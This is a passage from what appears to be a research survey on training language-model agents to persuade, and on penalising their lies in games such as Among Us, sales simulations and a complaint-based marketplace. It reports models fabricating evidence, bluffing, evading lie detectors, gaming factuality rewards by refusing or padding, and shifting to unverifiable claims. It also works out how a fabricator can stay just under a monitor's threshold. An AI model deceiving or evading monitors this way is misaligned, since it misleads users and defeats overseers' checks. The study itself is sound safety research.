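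Some of the fabrications were mistakes rather than lies. The researchers showed the prosecutors claims that the auditor had marked as fabricated and asked whether they were true. The models became worse at recognising the same fabricated claims as training went on, and they did worse when asked mid-argument than when asked separately. Wei and colleagues take the second result as a sign that pressure increases hallucination, meaning that the model believes what it has made up. But a prosecutor questioned mid-argument may be defending a claim it recognises as false, so the errors on the separate question are better evidence of real mistakes.

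Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies. Where a cell gives two figures, the first is for Qwen3-4B and the second for Qwen3-8B.

| Remedy | Change in misaligned strategies per game | Change in the juror's shift in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Describe good and bad strategies in the prompt | −6.2% and −13.8% before reinforcement learning, then mostly lost | – |
| Also train first on clean example arguments | −16% to −45% before reinforcement learning, then partly lost | – |
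| Describe the strategies and penalise misaligned ones, 200 steps | −56.7% and −55.3% | +27.3% and +26.0% |
| Same, after clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% and −60.5% | +31.0% and +48.5% |
| Train the model to recognise fabrications | Almost none, compared with ordinary persuasion training | – |

The effect of instructions and good examples faded because the reward still favoured the old behaviour. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a strategy was prohibited and then used it. Teaching the models to recognise fabrications raised their accuracy to nearly 100% but barely changed what they told the juror. A model that can recognise a fabrication still has an incentive to use it if the juror believes it.

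The penalty worked better, but it limited how much more persuasive the prosecutors became. They still ended training more persuasive than they had been at the start, while using fewer than half as many misaligned strategies. Without a penalty, the shift in belief grew by about 76% and 132% over training, but from a different prompt, so the comparison is rough.

Most of that reduction was in coercive strategies. Distortions of the evidence were harder to remove, perhaps partly because of how the penalty counts them. It deducts 0.3 for each type of strategy that appears at least once in a game, so further fabrications of the same type add nothing to it, as with a penalty applied once per turn. The model can easily drop a phrase that pressures the juror, but to avoid the deduction for fabrication it must remove every fabrication, including those it mistakes for evidence. Penalising each fabricated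 claim would test this explanation.

### Competing for an audience

Weaker pressure of the same kind has smaller effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each message was based on a real Amazon product description, candidate biography or news article. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each chose between two messages. In one method, the models learned to reproduce the messages that the majority preferred. In another, called text feedback, they also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The prompts told the models to stay truthful.

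GPT-4o then compared each message with its source. The table gives the results for text feedback on a test set of 1,024 sources per task. A preference of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Audience preferred the trained version | Misrepresentation or disinformation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
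| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both numbers are for Llama, but from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the method that raised it by 14.0% gained 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures combine the vote gain of one model with the disinformation of the other. The relative increases also make small changes look large. The 14.0% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. Qwen's results on social media are more worrying, since its rate of disinformation nearly tripled.

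El and Zou argue that models become more deceptive as they become more competitive, and the models did behave worse after training in 18 of the 20 comparisons. But gains in success were not closely tied to increases in deception. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou report strong positive correlations between success and harm in eight of ten cases, but these are weak evidence because each is based on only three versions of a model (one untrained and two trained).

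Their test with people suggests that most of the persuasive gain was honest. In 925 comparisons of Llama's pitches, people chose the text-feedback version 520 times (56.2%). Suppose 2.6% of the text-feedback pitches misrepresented the product, as in the main test, and each won every comparison instead of half. Those pitches would account for only 1.3 of the 6.2 points above 50%. The others must have improved in ways GPT-4o did not flag, perhaps through better writing and perhaps through misleading statements it missed.

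### How much honesty costs a salesperson

If some persuasive gains are honest, a developer might be able to remove deception without losing all of them. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Can LLMs Lie?*, using a language model as a salesperson who has three rounds to sell a product with known strengths and weaknesses to a buyer played by a fixed model. Each conversation receives an honesty score and a sales score. The researchers obtained a range of results by giving the salesperson different personalities in its prompt. The best sales scores at each level of honesty form a Pareto frontier, along which an agent can raise one score only by lowering the other.

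The researchers then steered the model, meaning they changed its internal activations as it generated text. To find a direction associated with lying, they compared its activations on 200 pairs of prompts in which only one prompt of each pair called for a lie. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction made the model more honest. In a separate test with prompts that told the model to lie, this raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%.

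For the salesperson, steering towards honesty generally lowered sales, but by less than choosing a more honest personality did. At each level of honesty, the steered agents sold more than the best prompted ones. Huan and colleagues call the improvement free, which is a slight overstatement because the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 61.3% to between 59.4% and 59.7%. The result comes from a small model and one buyer, and the paper does not compare steering with training on a penalty. Still, the result suggests that asking for honesty in a prompt can reduce sales more than is necessary to make an agent honest.

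### Letting the agent choose whether to deceive

Models also differ in how readily they deceive for a given reward. In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) let players choose their own side. Before each of three missions, five players secretly decide whether to cooperate or defect. Defectors sabotage the mission and try not to be found out. The designers set the points so that defectors score more on average, to offset the risk. The same rules appear in ten settings, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company.

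In more than 1,000 games between 12 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. The other ten ranged from 53% to 89%. The setting made a large difference for some models. Qwen2.5 cooperated in 95% of choices in the insurance setting but 12% in the fantasy setting, where defecting may have seemed like harmless play. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

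Agents that were more willing to deceive were not necessarily better at it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely defected, but it was the most successful when it did, and it had the highest overall rating. A developer therefore can't assume that a usually honest agent would deceive badly under a reward that favoured deception.

Olson and colleagues also multiplied every reward by ten and found that most of the open models hardly changed their choice of role. This is weak evidence that incentives don't matter, because multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which role is the better choice. Some models responded when only the points for exposing a defector increased. The rewards were also only numbers in a prompt, and such numbers had little effect in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments either.

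When the models deceived, they seldom told outright falsehoods. GPT-4o classified most of their deceptive remarks as attempts to influence the others or to shift the blame. False statements made up 9% of these remarks for one model, 1% for another and none for the remaining ten. Claude's proportions come from few games in which it was a defector, but the overall pattern agrees with Milkowski and Weninger's finding about equivocation.

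### When the two goals agree

Crawford and Sobel's result suggests changing what the speaker wants, as well as penalising lies. In the buyer and seller model, suppose a developer adds a share α of the buyer's gain or loss to the seller's reward. Selling a bad item is then worth 1 − α to the seller, so lying no longer benefits the seller once the penalty c exceeds 1 − α. With α = 0.5, the penalty has to exceed only 0.5, rather than 1. The developer needs to know whether each item was good, which a game engine already records.

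Sarkar and colleagues built a reward of this kind into *Among Us*. Before the discussion and after every message, the program asks each living crew member whom they would vote for. If B is the sum of the probabilities they assign to the real impostor, the crew member who has just spoken earns

r = B_after − B_before.

Crew members receive this reward, unlike an ordinary reward for persuasion, only for moving listeners towards the truth about who the impostor is. The impostor's reward for speaking has the opposite sign. Training also teaches crew members to predict the impostor from what they have seen and heard, so that they improve as listeners as well as speakers.

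Crews trained this way won about twice as often as crews trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from learning to listen, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. When the researchers then trained impostors against these crews, the crews' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

However, Sarkar and colleagues report that crew members still often "simply make up evidence" to get the right player ejected. An example shows why the reward allows this. Suppose Bo is the impostor, and Cy, Eli and Fay each assign a probability of 0.25 to this. If Ana says truthfully that she saw Bo walk into the Lab at tick 4, each of them moves to 0.40, and she earns 3 × 0.15 = 0.45. If she says that she saw him leave Storage, they move to 0.80, and she earns 3 × 0.55 = 1.65. Bo did leave Storage, but Ana was in the Lab and did not see it.

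A log-based penalty works well here because the program can check what Ana saw. If the monitor always detects the invention, any penalty weight above 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2 makes the true report the better choice. Without such a penalty, the agent learns to invent evidence against whomever it suspects. The reward discourages doing this to an innocent player during training, but nothing corrects a confident, mistaken agent afterwards.

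A developer might hope to avoid these problems by rewarding only wins. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* tested that approach in six games, training one player at a time while the others stayed fixed. The results were unstable:

| Game | Average reward (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) during training |
|---|---|
| Werewolf | Peaked near 0.88, ended near 0.38 |
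| Deception: Murder in Hong Kong | Peaked near 0.75, ended near 0.50 |
| Avalon | Rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 |
| Secret Hitler | Ended near 0.63 |
| One Night Werewolf | Ended close to where it began |
| Spyfall | Fairly flat, ending near 0.50 |

A single reward at the end of a game gives little information about which of many sentences helped. Rewards for narrower skills gave steadier improvement, particularly for reading the other players. But the reward for influence, like the others, did not depend on whether the player's statements were true. In one task, the trained player knew who the werewolf was and earned reward by steering votes towards somebody else. This training in effect rewarded the model directly for creating a false belief, and one model's team won far more often after it.

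The instability weakens the pull towards deception only by making everything harder to learn, so it is no reason to think that training on wins alone keeps agents honest. Agents will learn faster if a developer replaces the win with a more informative reward, but Wei and colleagues' prosecutors show the risk of using the listener's belief as that reward.

Persuasion does not always help an agent win, either. In another test from the same paper, Qwen3-4B played the villagers' side in Werewolf without any training. Its win rate fell from 21% to 12% when it was prompted to plan how to influence others, and rose to 34% when it also had to work out who the werewolves were. Not all the other models showed the drop, but it makes sense that influencing others hurts the speaker's own side when the speaker suspects the wrong player.

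### Less persuasive, or less successful

When the penalty for lying to the sceptical buyer rises from 0.9 to 1.1, sales of bad items fall from 27 to 0 per 100 items, while sales of good items rise from 27 to 30. The buyer now gains from the exchange. A developer who tracked only total sales, which drop from 54 to 30, could easily mistake the fall in persuasion for a fall in performance.

Wei and colleagues' trade-off between honesty and persuasion is ambiguous because they measure how far the prosecutor moves the juror, not whether the juror reaches the right verdict. A prosecutor who stops inventing evidence ought to convince the juror less often when the case is weak. One way to separate this effect from a loss of justified persuasion would be to have a juror read the evidence list without any prosecutor, then sort the cases by how strong it finds them. If the penalty reduces persuasion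 only in the weak cases, it has removed only persuasion that the evidence didn't justify. A reduction in the strong cases would mean that the prosecutor had become worse at arguing cases the evidence supports. The lost task reward in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiments should be broken down in the same way.

Agents can also succeed without persuading anyone. In *Avalon*, the Assassin can win at the end by naming the player who is Merlin. Training on wins taught a model in this role to give short, agreeable replies and rely on that guess. Some of Sarkar and colleagues' crews stopped speaking altogether. Only the impostor talked, so the crew voted out whoever spoke and won nearly every game. Keeping one crew member untrained prevented this, but until then the high win rate had hidden the loss of all useful conversation. A developer therefore needs to track wins, persuasion and the number of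 true claims separately.

Persuasion and success are harder to separate for Bo, because an impostor has to make the others believe something false. The Coup agents won almost as often after they gave up lying, but an impostor who stops misleading the crew will usually lose more votes. An impostor's win rate may therefore be expected to fall when a penalty works.

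## How trained agents adapt to a checker

If Bo's flags fall to zero during training, he may have stopped lying, or he may have found another way to avoid the penalty. Training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty while reducing the rest of the reward the least. The table lists what Bo could do at the meeting about Dee once he loses points for false claims about positions.

| Response | What Bo might say | Result of the log check | Evidence that training produces it |
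|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | "I was in Storage at tick 3" | True | Shown with accurate lie detectors |
| Silence | "I have nothing to add" | No claim | Shown in question answering |
| Saying less | "I was in the Lab at tick 5" | True | Shown in question answering |
| Padding | "Eli called this meeting, and five of us are here" | True | Shown in question answering |
| Vagueness | "I was over on the Lab side for a while" | Unverifiable, or no claim | Uninformative answers shown in question answering; vague alibis predicted |
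| Unverifiable claims | "I had no reason to hurt Dee" | Unverifiable | Predicted from experiments on code and logic |
| Evasion | A false alibi that the monitor misjudges | Wrongly passed | Shown with lie detectors; predicted for log checks |

None of these experiments trained players of a social deduction game against a log, so for Bo himself every row is a prediction.

### Saying less

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models with a reward that resembles a log check. A judge model split each long answer into claims and compared each claim with a reference text. The reward was 1 if the reference text supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus small deductions for garbled or uninformative writing.

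An all-or-nothing score favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right, an answer with five claims earns the point 59% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 12% of the time. The next table gives the average number of claims per answer before and after training, calculated by multiplying the published claim counts by the published accuracies.

| Model and task | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
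|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, general topics | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about a supplied document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, general topics | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| MiMo-7B, questions about a supplied document | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |

Unsupported claims fell in all six rows, which is an improvement. But supported claims also fell in five of them, and by roughly half when the model was given the document. The existing deduction for uninformative answers did not prevent the drop in supported claims.

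Some of the improvement also came from declining to answer. The trained Qwen models declined about 30% of the biography questions, and an answer with no claims counts as fully correct. The share of fully correct answers rose from 5% to 44%, but if 30 of those 44 points were refusals, only about one in five of the remaining answers was free of errors. The models also learned to decline before they learned to answer better. On short trivia questions, MiMo's wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its correct answers increased mostly afterwards.

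In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five published methods for reducing false statements and found more extreme cases. One method, KnowRL, gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Every run that used the learning rate in KnowRL's released code, or skipped a preliminary stage of supervised training, ended with the model refusing to answer. Another method, FAITH, reduced biographies to a single short sentence containing 0.6 claims on average, yet it had the highest share of supported claims of any method, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model.

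### Paying for true claims

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for true, specific statements as well as penalising it for false ones. Wang and colleagues tried a crude version, a bonus that grew with the number of claims relative to the original model's answer. The answers became longer, but they were less accurate on all three tasks than under any other option compared. The bonus counted false claims too, so once an answer contained one error, further errors increased the bonus without lowering the all-or-nothing score.

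Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, counted only supported claims. If an answer contains T claims, of which F have support, their full reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ,

where J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward accuracy, detail and relevance. An early run showed why the last one is necessary. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law.

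Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of these terms. The claim counts are averages per answer over six sets of questions. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer.

| Terms in the reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
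| Accuracy | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, large weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail but not relevance produced the most accurate but least useful answers. Adding a reward for relevance removed most of the padding, and the model still made more supported claims than before training. This is the best evidence that a bonus for true claims can counter a model's tendency to make fewer claims.

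The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues was less encouraging, as the share of supported claims rose by only one to three percentage points and the number of supported claims fell. But they ran a tenth of the original training and adjusted far fewer of the model's parameters, so their result is weak evidence about the full method. They also report that 36% of the biographies written by this model contained true but irrelevant claims. That was the lowest rate among the methods that answered at length (36% to 46%), so it is weak evidence that this reward caused the padding. The comparison between rows in Chen and colleagues' own table is stronger evidence that it did.

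In a game, a bonus could also make a lying penalty workable where it otherwise wouldn't be. In the earlier example, an honest claim was worth v = 0.2 and the monitor flagged q = 15% of honest claims. The penalty had to exceed 1.6 to deter lies and stay below 1.33 to keep honest speech worthwhile. If every claim that the monitor confirms earns a bonus a, honest speech beats silence while

w < (v + a(1 − q))/q.

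With a = 0.1, the upper limit rises to 1.9, so weights between 1.6 and 1.9 now work. To prevent padding, the developer could give the bonus only for answers to fixed questions, such as "Where were you at tick 3?" This would mostly help the crew. Bo's true answer, "Storage", could lose him the game, and a bonus of 0.1 is far too small to justify that risk.

### Evading a lie detector

An agent that stays silent or pads its messages at least avoids false statements. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies training in which a model could also keep lying, as long as the monitor missed it. Each of the 65,000 examples contains background facts, a question, a truthful response and a response that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has shown unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything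 unusual has happened. A response counts as deceptive if the prompt contradicts it, which is close to testing whether a claim in a game contradicts what a player observed.

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector was a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. They imagined a developer with cheap labellers, who prefer a lie when they don't recognise it, and expensive ones, who check whatever the detector flags. The simulated labels therefore gave a truthful response a value of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. Cundy and Gleave used these labels to train Llama 3.1 8B by two methods. In GRPO, the model generates its own responses, and a separate reward model trained on the labels scores them. In DPO, the model learns only from the fixed pairs of responses.

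| Method | Lies the detector caught in the training data | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The second row shows why a detector's accuracy should not be treated as fixed. If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie chosen at random scores 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p on average. At p = 0.57 that is 0.29, compared with 1 for the truth. But GRPO tried many responses and reinforced those that scored well, so the detector caught hardly any of the lies the agent ended up telling. The same problem affects the rule that a penalty must exceed G/p, where G is the gain from a lie, because the p that a developer measures before training may be much higher than the p for the lies the agent learns to tell.

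Detector accuracy still mattered a great deal. With GRPO, the model became mostly honest once the detector caught enough lies, though the paper gives different thresholds, from about 60% to 75%. One probable reason is that an accurate detector leaves too few undetected lies in the labelled data for the reward model to learn what distinguishes them. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model more exact information about the labels, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies, up from about 60%, before the model became mostly honest. A more capable learner may therefore need a more accurate detector.

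Exploration was the second factor. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, apparently because a model that never tries its own responses gets little feedback on which lies escape detection. That protection would be hard to keep in *Among Us*, where agents usually learn by playing and talking.

The third factor was how far the model could drift from its starting point. GRPO can include a KL penalty, which lowers the model's reward as its responses diverge from those of a reference model, here a mostly honest one. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak KL penalty led to roughly 90% undetected deception, while a strong one brought deception towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty's strength mattered much less. Some of the honesty in these experiments therefore came from the original model.

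A further test deducted points from flagged responses without review by an expensive labeller, as an automatic lying penalty would. The results were similar to the earlier ones unless the detector caught more than about 90% of lies. At that sensitivity, it also flagged many truthful responses, and the model in one run became much more deceptive. Cundy and Gleave call the result preliminary, but it is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which false positives make honesty a worse choice.

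All these rates come from one dataset and small models, with simulated labellers and GPT-4o judging the final responses, so the thresholds will not transfer directly to games. Code that compares a claimed position with a log should catch far more than 90% of the false claims it covers, which puts it in the favourable range on average. But its errors are systematic. A checker with no rule for denials misses a false "I never saw Dee" every time, and an exploring agent can find such a gap even when the checker's average accuracy is excellent.

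### An answer that no test can confirm

A checker that never makes a mistake can still encourage false answers if it can test only some of them. In Bottman and Oblomkov's code task, a model that answers "correct" always earns b, even if it is bluffing about a faulty program. A model that answers "buggy" earns r only if its counterexample works, which happens with probability s.

The threshold of sr/b = 1 follows from how GRPO compares answers, scoring each one by its reward minus the group's average. Suppose that k of n answers about a faulty program are bluffs and the rest are attempts at a counterexample. The expected scores are

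- bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − sr);
- attempt: k/n × (sr − b).

With eight answers, half of them bluffs, and b = 0.5, r = 1 and s = 0.7, a bluff scores −0.1 and an attempt +0.1. The signs depend only on whether sr is greater or less than b. If all eight answers are bluffs, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them, so a complete collapse into bluffing tends to be permanent.

This leaves out the programs that really are correct. Training on those pushes the model towards answering "correct", and the habit spreads to faulty programs. Bottman and Oblomkov's fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

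s̃r/b > 1 + κ,

where s̃ is the success rate on programs for which the model still gives both answers, and κ measures the push from the correct programs. At first κ is large, about 1 in the code task. It shrinks once the model handles the correct programs reliably, so a run with a ratio slightly above 1 first moves towards bluffing and then recovers. When they trained one model only on faulty programs, the early dip disappeared, and it reported 92% of bugs at step 10 instead of 26%. By step 30, though, it called every correct program buggy.

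The control condition that rewarded honest answers at random shows what the checker contributes. Both rewards had the same expected value at the start, but only the checker's reward grew as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, all nine runs with random rewards collapsed into bluffing. Of the nine runs with the checker, five ended at least 60% honest, some after first falling far below that. Two others ended between 20% and 60%, and two collapsed. In the runs that started at a ratio of 0.95, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which lifted the ratio above 1 before the honest attempts disappeared.

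The collapsed models had not simply lost the ability to tell the two kinds of logic problem apart. A classifier fitted to one model's internal activity before training still separated them afterwards, which supports describing the models' behaviour as "bluffing".

Bottman and Oblomkov's schedule starts with a high reward and later cuts it. The developer measures the trained model's new success rate and makes the cut only once that rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1. In one run of the easier logic task, a model trained this way stayed 89–99% honest after the cut to 0.95. Models trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6% and 48% honest before recovering. The schedule has worked only in small models on a synthetic task, with a single model trained on it at each level of difficulty.

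### From places to motives

A game log can refute "I was in the Lab at tick 3", but not "I went to the Lab because I was worried about Ana". Only the first claim can be penalised, much as a model exposes itself to a test by answering "buggy" but not by answering "correct". This suggests that an agent penalised for lying will talk less about places and more about motives, feelings and suspicions.

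The penalty formula gives the same prediction. Suppose an unverifiable claim raises the expected task reward by u. Since the monitor never flags it, it beats an honest claim about a position when

u > v − wq.

If v = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the unverifiable claim must be worth more than 0.2 with no penalty, more than 0.1 at w = 2, and more than 0.05 at w = 3. A heavier penalty therefore makes talk about motives more attractive to honest players as well as to Bo.

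The parallel is an inference and an imperfect one. Calling a faulty program "correct" is always false, while a claim about a motive may be true. Bottman and Oblomkov's models are also trained on a reward function, not against other players. If Cy learns that claims about motives carry no penalty, he may ignore them, which would lower u. Agents trained against listeners who don't adapt would not face this restraint.

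A better monitor would not stop agents from exploiting what the rules fail to penalise. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on checklists of what an answer should contain gave longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. Stronger checkers applied the checklist with fewer errors, but they did not reduce the problems caused by what it failed to penalise. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports a similar result for models that answer from source documents. Rewards for faithfulness to the source led the models to copy from it, and common defences only moved the problem elsewhere. If a developer started penalising claims about motives, Bo might switch to insinuating questions.

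### Noticing the change

A developer can at least find out whether the agent has adapted, and the best-supported way is to evaluate it with a monitor that played no part in training. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) shows that the training monitor is not enough, because one monitor in its experiments gave its lowest possible score while every run was still exploiting the reward. Cundy and Gleave likewise needed separate judgements from GPT-4o to discover that models which passed their detector were lying.

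*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) used three evaluation monitors that were separate from the training judge. The researchers also chose which version of the model to keep without using those monitors, because a developer who trains 20 agents and keeps the one that an evaluation monitor rates highest has made that monitor part of the training.

Replacing GPT-5.5 with another claim extractor would reveal whether Bo had learned wordings that GPT-5.5 misses. It would not reveal a shift towards claims about motives, because both monitors would mark those "unverifiable". The second monitor should instead measure something like whether Cy's beliefs about Bo's position at tick 3 become less accurate after Bo speaks. The developer should also vary the prompt, because an agent might be careful only when its prompt mentions the penalty. Wang and colleagues included an instruction to admit ignorance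 in half of a model's training prompts. When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model no longer declined any unanswerable questions.

Counting unverifiable claims takes less work. Suppose that Bo makes three true claims, two false ones and one unverifiable one per meeting before training, and one true claim and five unverifiable ones afterwards. The false share of his verifiable claims falls from 40% to zero. QUACK's published rates exclude unverifiable claims, so they would show only this improvement. But the share of unverifiable claims rises from one sixth to five sixths, which shows that Bo has mostly switched to claims that can't be checked.

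Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting claim counts and abstention rates for this reason. FLAME, one of the methods they retrained, raised accuracy on the short factual questions it attempted from 18.1% to 21.5%. But it also declined more questions, and its share of correct answers across all questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. These measures have helped diagnose abstention in question answering, but they are untested for detecting a shift towards unverifiable claims in a game. They also work better as a warning than as a second penalty, because a penalty on unverifiable claims would discourage statements the crew needs, such as Fay's "I think Bo seems nervous".

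## Where no game log exists

If Bo says "I went to the Lab because I was worried about Ana", the monitor has no record to check his reason against. Most statements outside a simulation have the same problem, because no program records the full state of the world while, for example, a sales agent describes a product. Some real agents leave a partial record. The command history of an agent that writes software is enough to check "I ran the tests", but not "I found no other problems".

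A developer can still use a simulator to prepare for settings that have no log. One way is to base the penalty on weaker evidence and use the game log only to measure how well that penalty works. Another is to use statements from games to train or test a detector that reads a model's internal activity and needs no log afterwards.

### A penalty based on complaints

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2027) takes the first approach, using a simulated online marketplace built from real product catalogues. Each merchant is a language model that writes a product listing. It sees its rivals' listings and some of the product's true attributes, and it may add further claims, such as that a jacket is waterproof. The simulator compares these additions with the full catalogue entry and calculates f, the share that the entry doesn't support. An unsupported addition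 may be a guess rather than a lie, since the merchant hasn't seen every attribute.

The platform never sees f or the catalogue entry. It sees only the share of buyers who complain:

D = p_det × H + p_false × (1 − H) + noise

The harm H is f multiplied by a factor that grows with the merchant's reputation, because trusted merchants reach more buyers. A misled buyer complains with probability p_det, and a satisfied one complains by mistake with probability p_false. These correspond to p and q in the lying penalty.

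Each merchant has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which affects its sales. Reputation recovers by ρ(1 − r) each round, where ρ is the rate of recovery, and falls by the penalty P. Yang and colleagues call their penalty CARP, for Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty:

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

The constant c sets the overall strength of the penalty. Complaints don't lower a merchant's reputation unless their rate exceeds the threshold τ. Without this threshold, a penalty of cD would keep an honest merchant's reputation at about 1 − c × p_false/ρ, where p_false is the expected rate of mistaken complaints. In the simulation, p_false is 5% and τ is about 7.5%, so the threshold is about 1.5 times the expected rate.

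The factor 1 + λr gives trusted merchants a larger penalty for the same excess of complaints. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted merchants less, so each fabrication produces fewer complaints. They set λ to about 3.6, which corresponds to misled buyers complaining 4.6 times as often about a merchant with the lowest reputation as about one with the highest. If 17.5% of buyers complain, the penalty is 0.17c at a reputation of 0.2 and 0.46c at a reputation of 1.

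Honest merchants kept 100% of their sales under CARP. They kept 91% under a strong flat penalty, 96% under each of three established methods for scoring reputation or detecting changes, and 89% under CARP without the tolerance band. CARP had the best overall result for all four models tested, counting both misled buyers and honest merchants' lost sales.

The 100% figure depends on honest merchants' complaint rates staying inside the band. If an honest merchant has 100 buyers a round and each has a 5% chance of complaining by mistake, the merchant's complaint rate would exceed 7.5% in about one round in eight. With 1,000 buyers, this would almost never happen. A real platform would need a wider band for small merchants, or would have to collect their complaints over a longer period.

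The platform would also have to estimate p_false. Yang and colleagues suggest using the low end of the complaint rates across all merchants, assuming that nearly honest merchants are the largest group. If most merchants fabricate, as the models in this study did under competitive pressure, the estimate will be too high unless the platform uses a rate from lower in the range. Some fabrication would then fall within the band and go unpenalised.

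### What a careful liar can hide

A merchant can avoid the penalty entirely by fabricating just enough to keep its complaint rate at τ. If the band extends a fraction m above p_false, and the merchant has the highest reputation, setting D = (1 + m)p_false gives

f* = m × p_false/(p_det − p_false).

With m = 0.5 and p_false = 5%, the merchant can hide this much:

| Misled buyers who complain | Added claims it can fabricate without penalty |
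|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 7.5% or fewer | 100% |

Yang and colleagues report that this worst-case liar causes harm of 0.023 under their standard conditions, on a scale where 1 means every buyer is misled. The harm rises to 0.088 when only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 0.125 when mistaken complaints are four times as common.

The first figure seems too optimistic by the paper's own assumptions. A merchant that is never penalised reaches the highest reputation, where buyers complain least. Even if every misled customer of the least trusted merchant complained, only about 22% of the most trusted merchant's misled customers would. At that rate, the most trusted merchant could fabricate 15% of its additions. The factor 1 + λr doesn't change this, because inside the band it multiplies zero.

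The method also works much better for claims that buyers can check themselves. A buyer discovers that a jacket isn't waterproof the first time it rains, but may never discover that a food isn't organic or that a cream was never clinically tested. Yang and colleagues give all three as examples of fabrication. Few misled buyers would complain about the last two, so a merchant could make such false claims with little risk of detection.

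Merchants did not find the safe level of fabrication through ordinary prompting. When Yang and colleagues told them about the band and advised them to stay just inside it, the merchants overshot, fabricating 47% to 77% of their additions and losing reputation. These models weren't trained on the penalty, however, and a trained merchant might get much closer to f*.

### Why the penalty needed a prompt to reflect

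Yang and colleagues first tried asking for honesty, using six wordings that included a strict prohibition, an appeal to ethics and a checklist. Under pressure to win sales, the merchants still fabricated 43% to 93% of their additions, compared with 82% to 99% without an honesty instruction. The most effective wording warned that fabrication would lead to complaints and a penalty. It lowered the fabrication rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but left it at 81% for Gemma 3 27B and 72% for Llama 3.3 70B.

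Contradictory prompts partly explain these numbers. The prompt that asked for honesty also told the merchant that its "ONLY objective" was to beat its competitors on attractiveness. A second version, in which merchants fabricated 52% to 83% of their additions, told them to ignore generic disclaimers. The experiment shows that models often follow a conflicting instruction over a request for honesty, which is relevant to real merchants who want sales. It is weaker evidence of how these models respond to a request for honesty alone, and all four are now old.

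The penalty by itself did no better. Yang and colleagues compared four conditions over six rounds, some of which added a short note to the merchant's prompt:

| Penalty for complaints | Note in the prompt | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting point |
| No | General advice to review the listing's wording and organisation | Almost none |
| Yes | The same general advice | Almost none |
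| Yes | A prompt to reflect on the fall in reputation | Down by 17 to 62 percentage points |

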